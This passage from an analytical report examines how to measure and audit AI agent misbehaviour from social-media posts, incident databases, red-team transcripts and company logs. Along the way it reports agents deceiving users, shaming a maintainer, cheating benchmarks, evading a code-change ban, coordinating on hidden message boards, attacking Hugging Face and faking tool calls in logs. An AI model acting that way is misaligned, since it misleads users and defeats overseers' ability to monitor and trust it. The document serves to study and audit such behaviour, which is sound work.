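| Incidents from people who run agents | 50 | 295 |
| Incidents from others | 15 | 24 |
| All incidents | 65 | 319 |

These invented numbers reproduce both of the study's series exactly, even though only the number of posts each group writes changes. Agents could have misbehaved at a constant rate while the number of people running them grew sixfold. The same reasoning applies if the number of users stayed level but they became more willing to post, or if programmers learned that a screenshot of an agent's confession gets attention.

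The study also includes a regression that estimated growth of about 47% a month. When the researchers controlled for the volume of the two other series, the daily growth coefficient fell from 0.013 to 0.008, or about 27% a month, but remained statistically significant. The regression has the same weakness as the simple comparison, because neither series measures how many people use agents or how readily they post.

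A better denominator would be the number of agent runs each month, which developers know and outsiders mostly don't. Dividing incidents by runs would correct for growth in use, but the result would still depend on the three factors that determine whether a bad run gets counted, as well as on the true rate. A monthly survey asking a fixed panel of agent users what went wrong, and whether they posted about it, could separate some of these.

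Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that the rise could reflect a growing tendency to scheme, wider or heavier use of agents, or changes in reporting, and they list several releases of more agentic models during the period. In one passage they suggest that the data can indicate whether prevalence is rising or falling, but the evidence better supports their statement elsewhere that the method can't reliably track changes in models' propensity to scheme.

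They list other limitations. Screenshots may be fake, and the model may misclassify an ordinary malfunction as scheming. In some cases the main evidence is the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its decision. X overrepresents technology professionals, and many users never report what they see. The search terms are also all in English, apart from product names and emojis.

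The study's claim that such incidents occur is better supported. In the one case that scored 8, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and after a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post shaming him. The maintainer documented this himself, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which contained no request for such behavior. This is better evidence than an anonymous screenshot because two people involved supplied separate parts of the record.

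Shaffer Shane and colleagues regard public chat links as impossible to fake because the company's own website displays the conversation. But a link may not show the custom instructions or earlier chats that influenced the answer.

### Published criticism and later counts

In *AI Reality Check*, an episode of his podcast, Newport (2026) attributes the rise to OpenClaw, an open-source framework that lets people build their own agents. He dates its public launch to January 25, 2026, just before the count rose sharply, while the study lists it among the releases of November 2025. He says amateurs gave unreliable agents access to their computers, and tweeting about the results became a trend. If so, the rise reflects more use of agents and more posting about them, which the comparison series don't rule out.

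Two of his other points are weaker. He attributes the largest spike, around February 24, to many people tweeting about the deletion of Yue's emails. The study merged those 112 posts into one incident, so they can't have inflated the total of 698, though the story may have prompted other people to post about their own incidents. He also says all the examples in the *Guardian*'s coverage involved OpenClaw, but one of them, an agent that got around a ban on changing code by creating a second agent, appears to match a case in the study that involved Google's Gemini in a coding tool.

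The journalist Satyen Bordoloi rightly objects that the posts already favored strange behavior and that a random sample of chats was needed. But he divides 698 by 183,420 and concludes that AI shows no scheming 99.61% of the time. The 183,420 are social media posts that a filter picked out as worrying. The ones that scored low were mostly jokes, complaints and weak evidence, not runs in which an AI behaved well, so the ratio doesn't measure how often AI misbehaves. His proposed sample of 100 users would also be too small. Even if none of them had met the behavior, the rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three.

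Some press coverage made the opposite mistake. Common Dreams reported that chatbots "are increasingly going rogue", which treats a count of posts as a rate of behavior.

The Centre has continued counting incidents through its Loss of Control Observatory. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports more than 300 in July 2026, almost double June's total, and more than 1,600 since the start of the year. The researchers cautioned that posts on X give only a partial picture.

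The July count looks less dramatic next to the original study, which found 319 incidents in the 32 days to March 12, or about 10 a day. July's rate was about the same if its total was only slightly above 300. If growth had continued at 47% a month, July would have had about 1,900 incidents. June had a little over half as many as July, well below the March level. Perhaps agents behaved better in spring and worse again in summer, but swings in attention, product launches or changes to the search could also produce this pattern. An auditor would need to know whether the search terms, scoring model and threshold had stayed the same since March.

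### Incident databases built from news reports

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor collect incidents largely from news reports. For an incident to be included, someone usually has to notice the failure and tell a reporter, an editor has to think it worth publishing, and the database's staff or software has to find and classify the article. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that this process favors events that are novel, emotional or clearly harmful, especially deaths, over technical failures such as an agent exceeding its permissions. They found that the AI Incident Database held only a small fraction of the incidents they had collected from posts on X. Different criteria probably explain part of the gap, since many of the posts described no real harm.

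The number of new entries also depends on how fast the editors work. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 109 new entries for February to April 2026. For May to July, the AI Incident Database lists 148 entries (numbers 1471 to 1618), 36% more. But the first entry describes an event from March 18, in the previous quarter, and editors keep adding older cases. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* states that the figures for past years keep changing and that the database probably undercounts incidents because it relies on media reports. Recent months are the least complete, so an apparent decline at the end of a chart may disappear a year later.

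The OECD's monitor is much larger, with about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. It groups news articles about the same event, so its sampling unit is a news story. In March it recorded the nearly 700 cases in the Centre's study as one entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). The 300 or so cases from July became another, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Counting entries would therefore give two incidents for about a thousand cases.

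Software also assigns the monitor's classifications, which can be inconsistent. In September 2025, news outlets covered a laboratory study of deception by OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research. The entry *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* lists an article that three outlets ran under the same headline. The software classified TechCrunch's version as a hazard, meaning a plausible future harm, but the versions on Yahoo! Finance and RocketNews as "complementary information". It classified a MediaNama article on the same study as an incident, meaning harm had already occurred. A trend in these labels could come from changes in how journalists phrase their stories.

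MIT researchers use language models to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by type of risk and harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with expert reviewers. Such a test can show whether the labels are reliable, but not whether the reports represent all incidents, because, as MIT notes, the database relies on submissions from the public and experts.

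The OECD notes that AI incidents have received more media attention lately but make up a falling share of all AI news, so the growth in entries partly reflects growth in journalism about AI. The share may have fallen only because articles about investment or new products increased faster, so it doesn't prove that AI has become safer. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalog of agent failures, also relies mostly on public reports and may omit worse cases that nobody disclosed.

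### The comparison with drug side effects

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method with the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients and doctors report suspected side effects of medicines. The regulator can't verify every report, but the collection is still valuable. Such schemes miss most side effects. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that a median of 94% went unreported.

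Drug regulators use reports mainly to decide what to investigate. They can also compare the reports with prescription figures and test a suspicion against patient records or in a controlled study. For AI agents, the equivalents would be usage figures and random samples of logs, but developers hold most of this data.

Regulators also have a way of screening reports without knowing how many people took a drug. They calculate what share of a drug's reports mention a particular side effect and divide it by the same share for all other drugs. An auditor could do this with agents:

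| | Reports of deleted files | Other reports | Share with deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| All other agents | 100 | 900 | 10% |

The ratio is 3, which would justify a closer look at how agent A handles files. Having more users than the other agents, or users who complain more about everything, wouldn't change the ratio, because both would raise A's other reports by the same factor. But the ratio can rise even when A deletes no more files than before. A famous story about A deleting someone's emails may encourage its users to report deletions in particular. And if A's developer fixes every other problem, deletions will make up a larger share of its reports.

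### Shared and donated chats

People also publish chats that don't involve misbehavior, and researchers have used these to study what people use AI for. In November 2025 the *Washington Post* analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared through public links and the Internet Archive had preserved. People talked about their emotions in about 10% of them. OpenAI's study of consumer accounts sampled messages at random and found that 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection.

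If the two categories were the same, emotional chats would have been about six times as likely as others to end up in the newspaper's collection. The real factor could be quite different, because the categories don't quite match and the newspaper counted conversations while OpenAI counted messages. Still, we should expect some difference. Users create links to chats that somebody else might want to read, and people are more likely to want to read a surprising or moving conversation than a corrected email. The Internet Archive then has to come across the link.

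WildChat, released in 2024, is a dataset of about a million conversations, collected through a website that gave people free access to ChatGPT's models in return for permission to publish their chats. In a sample of English opening prompts, about 62% asked for help with writing, including fiction. In OpenAI's study, writing made up 36% of messages in July 2024, shortly after WildChat's collection ended. Free access without an account may have attracted people who wanted to generate a lot of text or preferred to stay anonymous. Automatic filters marked more than 10% of users' messages in WildChat as toxic, but this figure can't be generalized to all ChatGPT users. The models in the dataset are now several generations old, so it is mainly of historical interest for an audit.

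Donated histories reduce one of these biases, because people who hand over everything they have, as the 1,252 donors mentioned earlier largely did, don't choose individual chats for being interesting. The sample still depends on who chooses to donate, and somebody with an embarrassing history can decline to take part or delete chats first.

OpenAI's random sample is a better guide to ordinary use than the shared chats, but it excludes some accounts, so a gap between the two reflects the difference between two incomplete sampling frames. For an audit of harm, the shared chats may contain cases that OpenAI's sample lacks, such as a chat that the user published and later deleted from their account.

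### Agent message boards

In September 2026, Reuters covered a report on thousands of AI agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that had used an abandoned German wiki as a message board to exchange answers to a timed test. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was sharing more such sites within hours. He had given the report's data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names the agents gave themselves and the phrases they reused.

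Volunteers then organized a group called Swarmchasers and traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, one of them a wiki for a high school chemistry class. The report's own list grew by 10 sites. Within about a week, the number of known sites went from one to more than a dozen. A chart of sites by date of discovery would show a sharp rise because people had started looking.

The new finds also need more caution than the first. Axios notes that most consist of a handful of posts, that much of the activity lacks independent confirmation, and that volunteers usually can't tell which company's agents were involved. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. Searching for known names and phrases finds agents that resemble those already discovered, and would miss a group that used other names or a less recognizable style.

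The overlap between two separate searches can sometimes be used to estimate how much both missed. Biologists use this method to count animals. If one search finds 14 sites, another finds 11, and 7 are on both lists, the estimated total is 14 × 11 / 7, or 22. The formula assumes that the searches are independent. Here they weren't, because the volunteers started from the researchers' data and the two groups may have learned of sites from each other. Shared clues increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. An independent team would have to start from different clues, such as unusual editing patterns on abandoned wikis.

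To find out whether such activity is growing, the researchers would have to use the same search method for every month and date each post by when the agent wrote it. Even then, the early months would be missing posts from sites that have since gone offline.

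## Reading red-team and evaluation transcripts

Red-teamers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. Their transcripts record a deliberate search for strange chats, whereas most people who post one online came across it by accident. Evaluation transcripts come from running a model on a set of tasks, called a benchmark, and scoring the results.

A benchmark's list of tasks can serve as a sampling frame. For their worked example, Dubois and colleagues ran agents ten times on each of the 40 hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark, for a total of 400 runs. An auditor with the list of challenges knows which runs should exist and can sample them at random. But the challenges come from four hacking competitions rather than users' requests, so even a perfect sample of the runs shows only how the agent handles those 40 challenges.

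Red-team records usually lack even a list of runs. Testers make up prompts as they go, drop the ones that don't work, stop when they succeed and save the most striking results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes competitions to develop new attacks, which give participants little reason to record the attacks that failed. The international guidance on automated evaluations from NAAIMES (2026) leaves red-team testing and the interpretation of results out of its scope.

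### Success rates and testers' effort

A red team's success rate depends on how hard the testers tried as well as on the model. Suppose each attempt to make a model reveal a password has a 1% chance of working, whatever happened before:

| Attempts allowed per session | Sessions in which the testers succeed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

The model is the same in every row. In practice, testers learn from failed attempts, so a skilled team would succeed sooner. Some goals may be impossible to achieve, however long anyone tries.

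Success rates are also harder to estimate when testers stop at their first success. If each attempt has a 10% chance of working, testers need ten attempts on average. Dividing total successes by total attempts gives the correct 10%, but averaging the testers' individual success rates gives about 26%, because a tester who succeeds on the first try counts as 100%. If the testers save only the attempts that worked, an auditor who doesn't know the number of failed attempts can't recover the 10% from the archive.

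Saved prompts are also a poor way to compare models. Suppose testers try 1,000 prompts on model A, each with a 10% chance of working, and keep the 100 that work. They then try those 100 on model B, which is equally vulnerable, and about 10 work. Model B looks ten times as safe, but if the testers reran the 100 prompts on model A, only about 10 would work there too.

Testers also change the conditions on purpose. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) turned on internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to test the limits of what some agents could do. Some of its prompts were also misconfigured. In some runs, the agents went beyond their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended. These runs are good evidence that the agents can behave this way, but how often they did so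 doesn't carry over to customers who have the filters on.

### Existence, severity and comparison

Red-team records are well suited to showing that a behavior exists. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that a safety analysis may need only a few confirmed incidents. Their example is a coding agent that deletes databases. Because this is rare, people can easily check the few cases a search finds, so the search should above all avoid missing any.

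The records also show that failures can be at least as bad as the worst one the testers found. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report a test from CAISI's archive in which GPT-4o had to exploit a specific software flaw to make a server stop responding. Instead, it overwhelmed the server with an endless stream of random data. This only spoils a score on a test machine, but the same command could cause an outage on a customer's server. An auditor would need to check whether the customer's agent has the access to send it.

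Comparing models requires running them under the same protocol, with the same tasks, tools, instructions, time limits and number of attempts. CAISI's archive doesn't always meet this standard, because CAISI collected the data for other purposes. On Cybench, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge by looking up the answer online, and one such case for the older model o3, but it had run the models different numbers of times. Even with equal numbers of runs and no difference between the models, four cases would split at least this unevenly more than half the time. CAISI warns against reading its figures as absolute claims about any model.

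CAISI has a stronger result on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. It ran each model once on 498 tasks and found five cases in which o4-mini passed the tests without properly fixing the bug, and none for GPT-5, o3, Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1-0528. If the five models had been equally likely to do this, all five cases would have come from the same model only once in 625 times. CAISI searched for several kinds of cheating, which makes one lopsided result less surprising, but the difference is probably real.

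The rate of successful cheating on one benchmark may not hold on another. In CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws, several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks. The number of successful cheats therefore depends partly on how many loopholes the benchmark's designers left open. It also depends on the evaluator's settings. CAISI allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install software, and o3 twice used it to read a newer version of the code that contained the fix. Other evaluators ran the benchmark without internet access, so their agents couldn't have done this.

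### METR's catalog of agent incidents

METR's catalog of cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions contains both evaluation runs and incidents from real use. It lists 44 incidents, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still gave that number after the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. They entered the catalog in different ways:

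| Source | Incidents | How they entered |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own evaluations | 18 | METR picked the most interesting cases after a quick review |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 | An AI agent searched public documents, and METR kept every incident described in enough detail |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | As above |
| Companies taking part in METR's assessment | 2 | The companies shared them anonymously |

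METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own evaluations to be cheating and included 18 of them in its catalog. It thinks there were probably other cheating attempts that failed. It left out evaluations designed to provoke misaligned behavior. The 18 examples show what kinds of cheating occurred, but their average severity reflects what the reviewers found interesting.

Anthropic accounts for 21 of the 24 incidents from public documents. System cards are the reports that developers publish about new models, and Anthropic's describe individual incidents in detail. A developer that wrote only that it had seen "dozens of similar cases" would have added nothing to the catalog. Imagine two companies whose agents each cause 100 incidents:

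| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Noticed by the company | 70 | 30 |
| Described in public | 21 | 3 |

Company A appears seven times as often in the catalog because it notices more and publishes a larger share of what it notices. If buyers or regulators ranked companies' safety by this count, company A could improve its rank by publishing less.

The same problem affects comparisons between one company's models. The catalog has 13 incidents from Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 7 from Opus 4.7 and 1 from Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview may have more incidents because it misbehaved more often, was used more or was monitored more closely, or because its system card describes more cases individually.

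METR used Opus 4.7 to grade how severe each incident was within broad tiers, including seven of the model's own incidents. Dubois and colleagues warn that AI graders sometimes favor their own outputs or those of similar models. METR could test for this by having a different model grade the same incidents. METR also notes that public documents often give very little information about an incident, which makes grading harder.

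Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overstepping the task and some deception, and 5 involved steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. This is true of the incidents in the catalog, but an agent that erased the evidence would probably never have appeared there. METR's own evaluations offer slightly better evidence if the agents could not alter the logs, because the reviewers are unlikely to have passed over such a striking case.

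METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to notice or didn't report. Some evidence suggests that the unpublished record is far larger. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a September report by Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. If there were 20,000 and all of them met METR's definition, the catalog's 44 would be about 0.2% of the total. Many probably wouldn't meet it, so this isn't an estimate of the catalog's coverage.

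### Estimating the failure types nobody has seen

Testers also want to know how many kinds of failure they haven't found yet. Statisticians can estimate this using only the failures already found, provided the testers kept repeats of the same failure.

Suppose a red team records 200 failures and sorts them into 40 types, 15 of which occurred only once. If we remove each failure in turn, its type is missing from the other 199 in 15 cases. The next failure should therefore have about a 15 in 200 chance, or 7.5%, of being a new type. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing. If nine types occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 2% to 13%.

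The 7.5% is a share of failures, not of types. It could consist of a few types that the team narrowly missed or of hundreds of very rare ones. An estimator developed by the statistician Anne Chao gives a minimum for the number of types:

types seen + (types seen once)² / (2 × types seen twice) = 40 + 15²/(2 × 9) = 52.5.

So there are probably at least about 52 types, and the team has missed about 12 of them. The formula would give roughly the true total if all types were equally common, but it underestimates the number of unseen types when some are much rarer than others, so the result is a minimum. The estimate is also sensitive to small counts. If only five types had been seen twice, rather than nine types, it would be about 62.

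Both estimates depend on how the team defines a type. If it counts "deleted a spreadsheet" and "deleted a photo" as separate types, more types will occur only once and both estimates will usually rise. The team should settle its definitions before counting, and it can repeat the calculation with broader and narrower ones to see how much the estimates change.

The estimates also apply only if the same testers keep searching the same model with the same tools and methods. If they give the agent access to email for the first time, most of the next failures might be new, rather than 7.5%. Red-teamers tend to move on once they have documented a failure, which leaves fewer repeats and makes the estimate too high for a team that doesn't do this. In the extreme case, the team saves one transcript of each type, so all 40 types occur once and the formula predicts that every further failure will be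 new. The Good–Turing formula wouldn't work on METR's catalog either, because a reviewer looking for the most interesting cases will tend to leave out repeats.

If two teams search separately, the overlap between their lists gives another estimate, by the capture-recapture method used for the agent message boards in the previous section. Suppose one team finds 30 types and the other finds 40, with 12 on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all types, its 40 types imply a total of 100. The two lists together contain 58 types, so 42 would still be missing. Even if the searches were independent, chance alone would leave a range of roughly 65 to 130 for the total.

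Teams that use the same attack tools, read the same papers or copy each other's prompts tend to find the same failures. Suppose there are actually 200 types, 50 of which are easy to find with well-known methods:

| | Types | First team finds | Second team finds | Both find, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 25 | 30 | 15 |
| Hard | 150 | 5 | 10 | 0.3 |
| All | 200 | 30 | 40 | 15.3 |

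The estimate is 30 × 40 / 15.3, or about 78, which is well under half the true number. If both teams had found easy and hard types equally often, only about 6 types would have appeared on both lists. Failures that neither team could find don't affect the estimate. If another 300 types appear only after an agent has worked for several days, and neither team runs it that long, the estimate stays at 78.

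The estimate can also be too high. If the teams divide the work, with one attacking the agent's email tools and the other its coding tools, they might find only 4 types in common, and the estimate would be 300. A developer using this method should have both teams search the whole system without contact with each other, and preferably hire teams that work in different ways.

### Keeping and reading evaluation logs

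Evaluators have begun to publish guidance on reading logs, mostly for checking whether benchmark scores are correct. Auditors can use much of this guidance, but the order of the steps matters because an evaluator can discard the interesting runs before anyone reads them.

The evaluator should keep all runs, including those that crashed, timed out or ended in a refusal. Dubois and colleagues drop incomplete runs in their example, but add that this decision should depend on the purpose of the analysis. Suppose 40 of 400 runs time out, and the agent tried to cheat in 12 of those and in 8 of the others. The rate of attempted cheating is 20 in 400, or 5%, with all runs included and 8 in 360, or 2.2%, without the incomplete ones. An evaluator who keeps every run and marks how it ended can report both figures.

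The record of each run also has to be complete enough to interpret. Kirgis and colleagues point out that judging whether an agent cheated requires the full instructions it received. On one benchmark, CAISI told agents not to look up additional information about a software flaw, although it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. When CAISI rewrote its rules to make such distinctions clear, its AI reviewers raised fewer false alarms.

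Agents that cheat successfully end up among the passes, so an auditor who reads only failed runs will miss them. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend sampling both passes and failures, runs of different lengths, runs that barely passed or failed, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. They also suggest reading more of any rare but important category, such as conversations about a mental health crisis. An auditor who samples this way must record the sampling rates to weight the results afterwards.

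Failed runs can also contain serious misbehavior. CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks but that attempts were much more common. On Cybench, every model it checked had tried at least once to guess the answer without solving the challenge, and some did so in most of their attempts, but guessing never worked. Kirgis and colleagues recommend first calculating how often a behavior occurs in passes and in failures. Suppose an agent passes 100 of 400 runs and tries to cheat in 4 of the passes and 60 of the failures. Removing those 4 passes lowers its score only from 25% to 24%, but an auditor of its conduct should report that it tried to cheat in 64 of the 400 runs, or 16%.

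Agents sometimes fail a task because the benchmark is flawed. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent plays a customer service representative, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. Removing those tasks raised the share that agents completed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 agents. The search for errors began with tasks that nearly every agent had failed, so it may have been more likely to find flaws that lowered scores than flaws that raised them. Still, anyone who attributed every failed run to the agent would have blamed agents for many of the benchmark's errors.

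GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same, but simulated customers were roughly four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's rules. This comparison covers only 13 tasks, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

People can't read all of these transcripts themselves. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts and notes that many of the institute's transcripts run to dozens of pages. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* warns that spot checks easily miss rare behavior. Someone reading 50 of o4-mini's 498 runs at random would have had a 59% chance of missing all five in which the model passed without a proper fix.

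CAISI used AI reviewers, and people checked every successful case the reviewers reported. It also gave the reviewers the intended solution to each task and combined the judgments of several models. It recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, then discarding the false alarms. Dubois and colleagues also recommend reading a sample of the unflagged transcripts, as in the elusion test.

The final check should use transcripts that nobody has used to improve the reviewer's instructions. Kirgis and colleagues recommend this, but the example in Dubois and colleagues' guide doesn't fully follow it. After seeing the results on their validation set, Dubois and colleagues changed their definition of an indirect refusal and tested the new one on the same set. The change may well have improved the definition, but the second test can't show how well the reviewer would work on new transcripts.

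CAISI encourages evaluators to publish their transcripts, or at least those from a representative subset of tasks, because outsiders can then look for problems that the evaluator didn't know about. SWE-bench hosts the logs that developers submit with their scores. After users discovered that agents could look in the code's history to find the fixes for some bugs, they were able to search the older logs to check how much this had affected the published results.

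## Getting a sample the audited company did not choose

SWE-bench can publish its logs because they contain no private customer information. A company whose agents work for paying customers can't do that, so an auditor usually has to ask the company for a sample, and the company has an interest in what the sample shows.

Suppose a company holds 10,000 logs, of which 500 are bad, and gives the auditor 200 clean ones. A random draw of 200 would contain no bad logs only about 3 times in 100,000, so a clean random sample would be strong evidence against a failure rate of 5%. But a company that picks the logs itself can deliver 200 clean ones every time, whether it has no bad logs or 9,800, so the auditor learns only that the company has at least 200 clean logs.

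Including a few bad logs doesn't make the sample more informative about prevalence. If the company hands over 198 clean logs and two bad ones, it has admitted that the behavior exists, but the 1% rate is a result of its own selection. A plaintiff who picks the 200 worst logs produces a sample that overstates prevalence. A hand-picked sample can also pass checks of its overall makeup, so a plausible mix of transcripts doesn't rule out hand-picking.

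### Reading silence as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that applies to withheld logs. If a seller can prove its product is good but doesn't, buyers should assume it's bad.

Suppose five companies have failure rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Buyers know these five rates but not which company has which, and any company can publish proof of its own. If all five stay silent, buyers expect 3% from each, so the company with 1% gains by publishing. The remaining four then average 3.5%, which gives the company with 2% a reason to publish too. Each disclosure raises the average for the rest until only the company with 5% has nothing to gain by publishing, and buyers can infer its rate from its silence.

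An auditor can announce in advance that any log the company withholds will count as bad. The company then has a reason to hand over every log or, if that's impractical, to let someone else draw the sample.

The argument fails when outsiders don't know whether a company has a result to disclose. Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, analyzed this problem in 1985. Suppose each of the five companies has only a 50% chance of having measured its failure rate. A silent company may then be hiding a bad result or may have no result. Companies that know their rate is 1%, 2% or 3% publish it, while those that know it's 4% or 5% stay silent. Buyers expect a rate of about 3.4% from a silent company, which is lower than either hidden rate. A company that expects bad results also has a reason not to measure its failure rate or keep logs.

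A company's silence is also hard to interpret when the company has other reasons not to publish, such as protecting customers' data or avoiding helping competitors. And the argument works only if the audience is suspicious enough. In laboratory experiments published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people who received no information didn't assume the worst often enough, so those who withheld bad results benefited.

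### Fixing the list before the draw

A better solution is to take the choice of sample away from the company. Each of the procedure's five steps blocks a different way of influencing it.

| Step | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The company lists every transcript in a manifest | Offering only the transcripts it likes |
| The company publishes a hash of the manifest | Changing the list or the transcripts later |
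| The auditor compares the manifest with independent records | Leaving transcripts off the list or adding fake ones |
| A public random number picks the transcripts | Repeating the draw until the result looks good |
| The auditor counts every missing transcript | Losing or replacing the bad ones |

The manifest has one line for each transcript in the target population, with its identifier, date, product and length. It doesn't need to contain any of the text. If a customer's contract forbids storing conversations, the company can still list that customer's runs from its usage records and mark them as having no text, so the auditor knows how much of the population can't be read.

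A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Anyone with the file can recompute the string, but if the hash function is good, nobody can feasibly construct a different file that gives the same string. The company puts a hash of each transcript in the manifest and then publishes a hash of the whole manifest. If it later deletes a line from the manifest or edits a transcript, the hashes no longer match. Somebody could guess the text of a short or predictable transcript and check the guess against the hash, so the company should add a secret random string to each transcript before hashing it.

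A company that makes its first commitment when the audit begins has had months to delete awkward logs. Publishing a hash of its logs every day would make most such deletions detectable, because once an October log is deleted, the remaining logs no longer match October's hash. Nian and colleagues describe logs in which each entry is linked to the previous one by a hash, so changing an old entry invalidates the links after it. They tested software that checks an agent's actions before they run and keeps a tamper-evident record of them. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, so delay is a weak reason for refusing to keep such records.

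Like a signature, a hash can't show that the original record was accurate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers OpenAI agents that shared an unauthorized message board in July, many of which went on to attack Hugging Face. About 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained tool calls the agents had faked, so the log showed one command while the computer ran another. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but a hash would have preserved the false entries as reliably as the true ones.

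### Testing whether the list is complete

An auditor can't find omitted transcripts by sampling from the manifest, because they aren't on it. Accountants have the same problem with unrecorded debts and sales. To test whether a company's books are complete, they start from documents outside the ledger, such as delivery notes, and check that each one has an entry. To test whether the entries are real, they trace them back to the documents.

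An auditor of transcripts needs both tests. To test completeness, the auditor might pick 60 billing records at random and look for each session in the manifest. If all 60 are there, the rule of three puts the missing share below about 5%. This limit applies only to billed sessions. Sessions from free accounts, employees' own use and unbilled test runs could be missing from both lists.

Checking in the other direction, from the manifest to the bills, catches padding. If the company with 500 bad logs in 10,000 added 90,000 invented clean ones, its apparent failure rate would drop from 5% to 0.5%. But the auditor would notice that most of the entries drawn from the manifest had no matching bill.

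Sixty records are enough to catch a company that dropped all 500 bad logs from its list of 10,000, but not one that dropped a few especially damaging ones:

| Share of billed sessions missing | Chance that 60 records reveal a gap | With 300 records | With 3,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 45% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 3% | 26% |

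A weak completeness test also limits what the auditor can conclude from the transcripts. If the auditor draws 300 transcripts from the manifest and finds none that are bad, the rate of bad transcripts among those listed is below about 1%. But if up to 5% of all transcripts are missing from the manifest, and all of those could be bad, the overall rate could still be about 6%. Tracing 3,000 billing records instead of 60 would lower the limit on the overall rate to about 1.1%. The limits on the listed rate and the missing share each hold with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90%. Tracing a record only requires looking up an identifier, so software can often check every billing record against the manifest.

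The company usually holds the billing records too, and it could remove the same sessions from both systems. Customers' copies of their invoices and cloud providers' usage records are harder for it to alter. The auditor can also run its own sessions from ordinary accounts and later check that they appear in the manifest. This works for free products too, as long as the company can't recognize the auditor's accounts.

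METR and Redwood Research ran a completeness test of this kind in the Hugging Face investigation. On their first two visits, their three investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search is more likely to find agents that took part in the attack, so it would be a poor way to estimate the share of the message board's users that attacked. METR eventually put that share at about 700 out of 1,200.

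After the investigators reported the limits of their data, OpenAI invited them back to look at a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for the message board's address. To test how much of the board's activity their transcripts now covered, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from a copy of the board and tried to find the action that had posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. With a sample of 100 messages, they could put the missing share below 5% at the usual confidence level only if they failed to trace at most one message.

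The investigators also found that most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, so they estimated that the share of activity they could read was lower, a little over 90%. The test could reveal a missing agent only if it had posted messages, so it would not have found one that only read the board or communicated somewhere else. It was more likely to find agents that posted often. OpenAI had also supplied the copy of the board, a week after the period under investigation, and by then the agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

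### Drawing the sample and counting what is missing

After the company publishes its hash, the auditor needs a random number, called the seed, that neither side controls. A program uses the seed to pick lines from the manifest. If the program is public, anyone with the manifest and the seed can repeat the draw and get the same transcripts.

The company must not choose the seed, because it could try seeds until one gave a clean sample. If 500 of 10,000 transcripts are bad, a random draw of 200 contains no bad ones about once in 32,000 tries, and a computer can try that many seeds in seconds. The company also must not know the seed before it fixes the manifest, because it could then put clean transcripts on the lines the program will pick. For the seed, the two sides can agree in advance to use the result of a future public lottery, or they can roll dice in front of witnesses.

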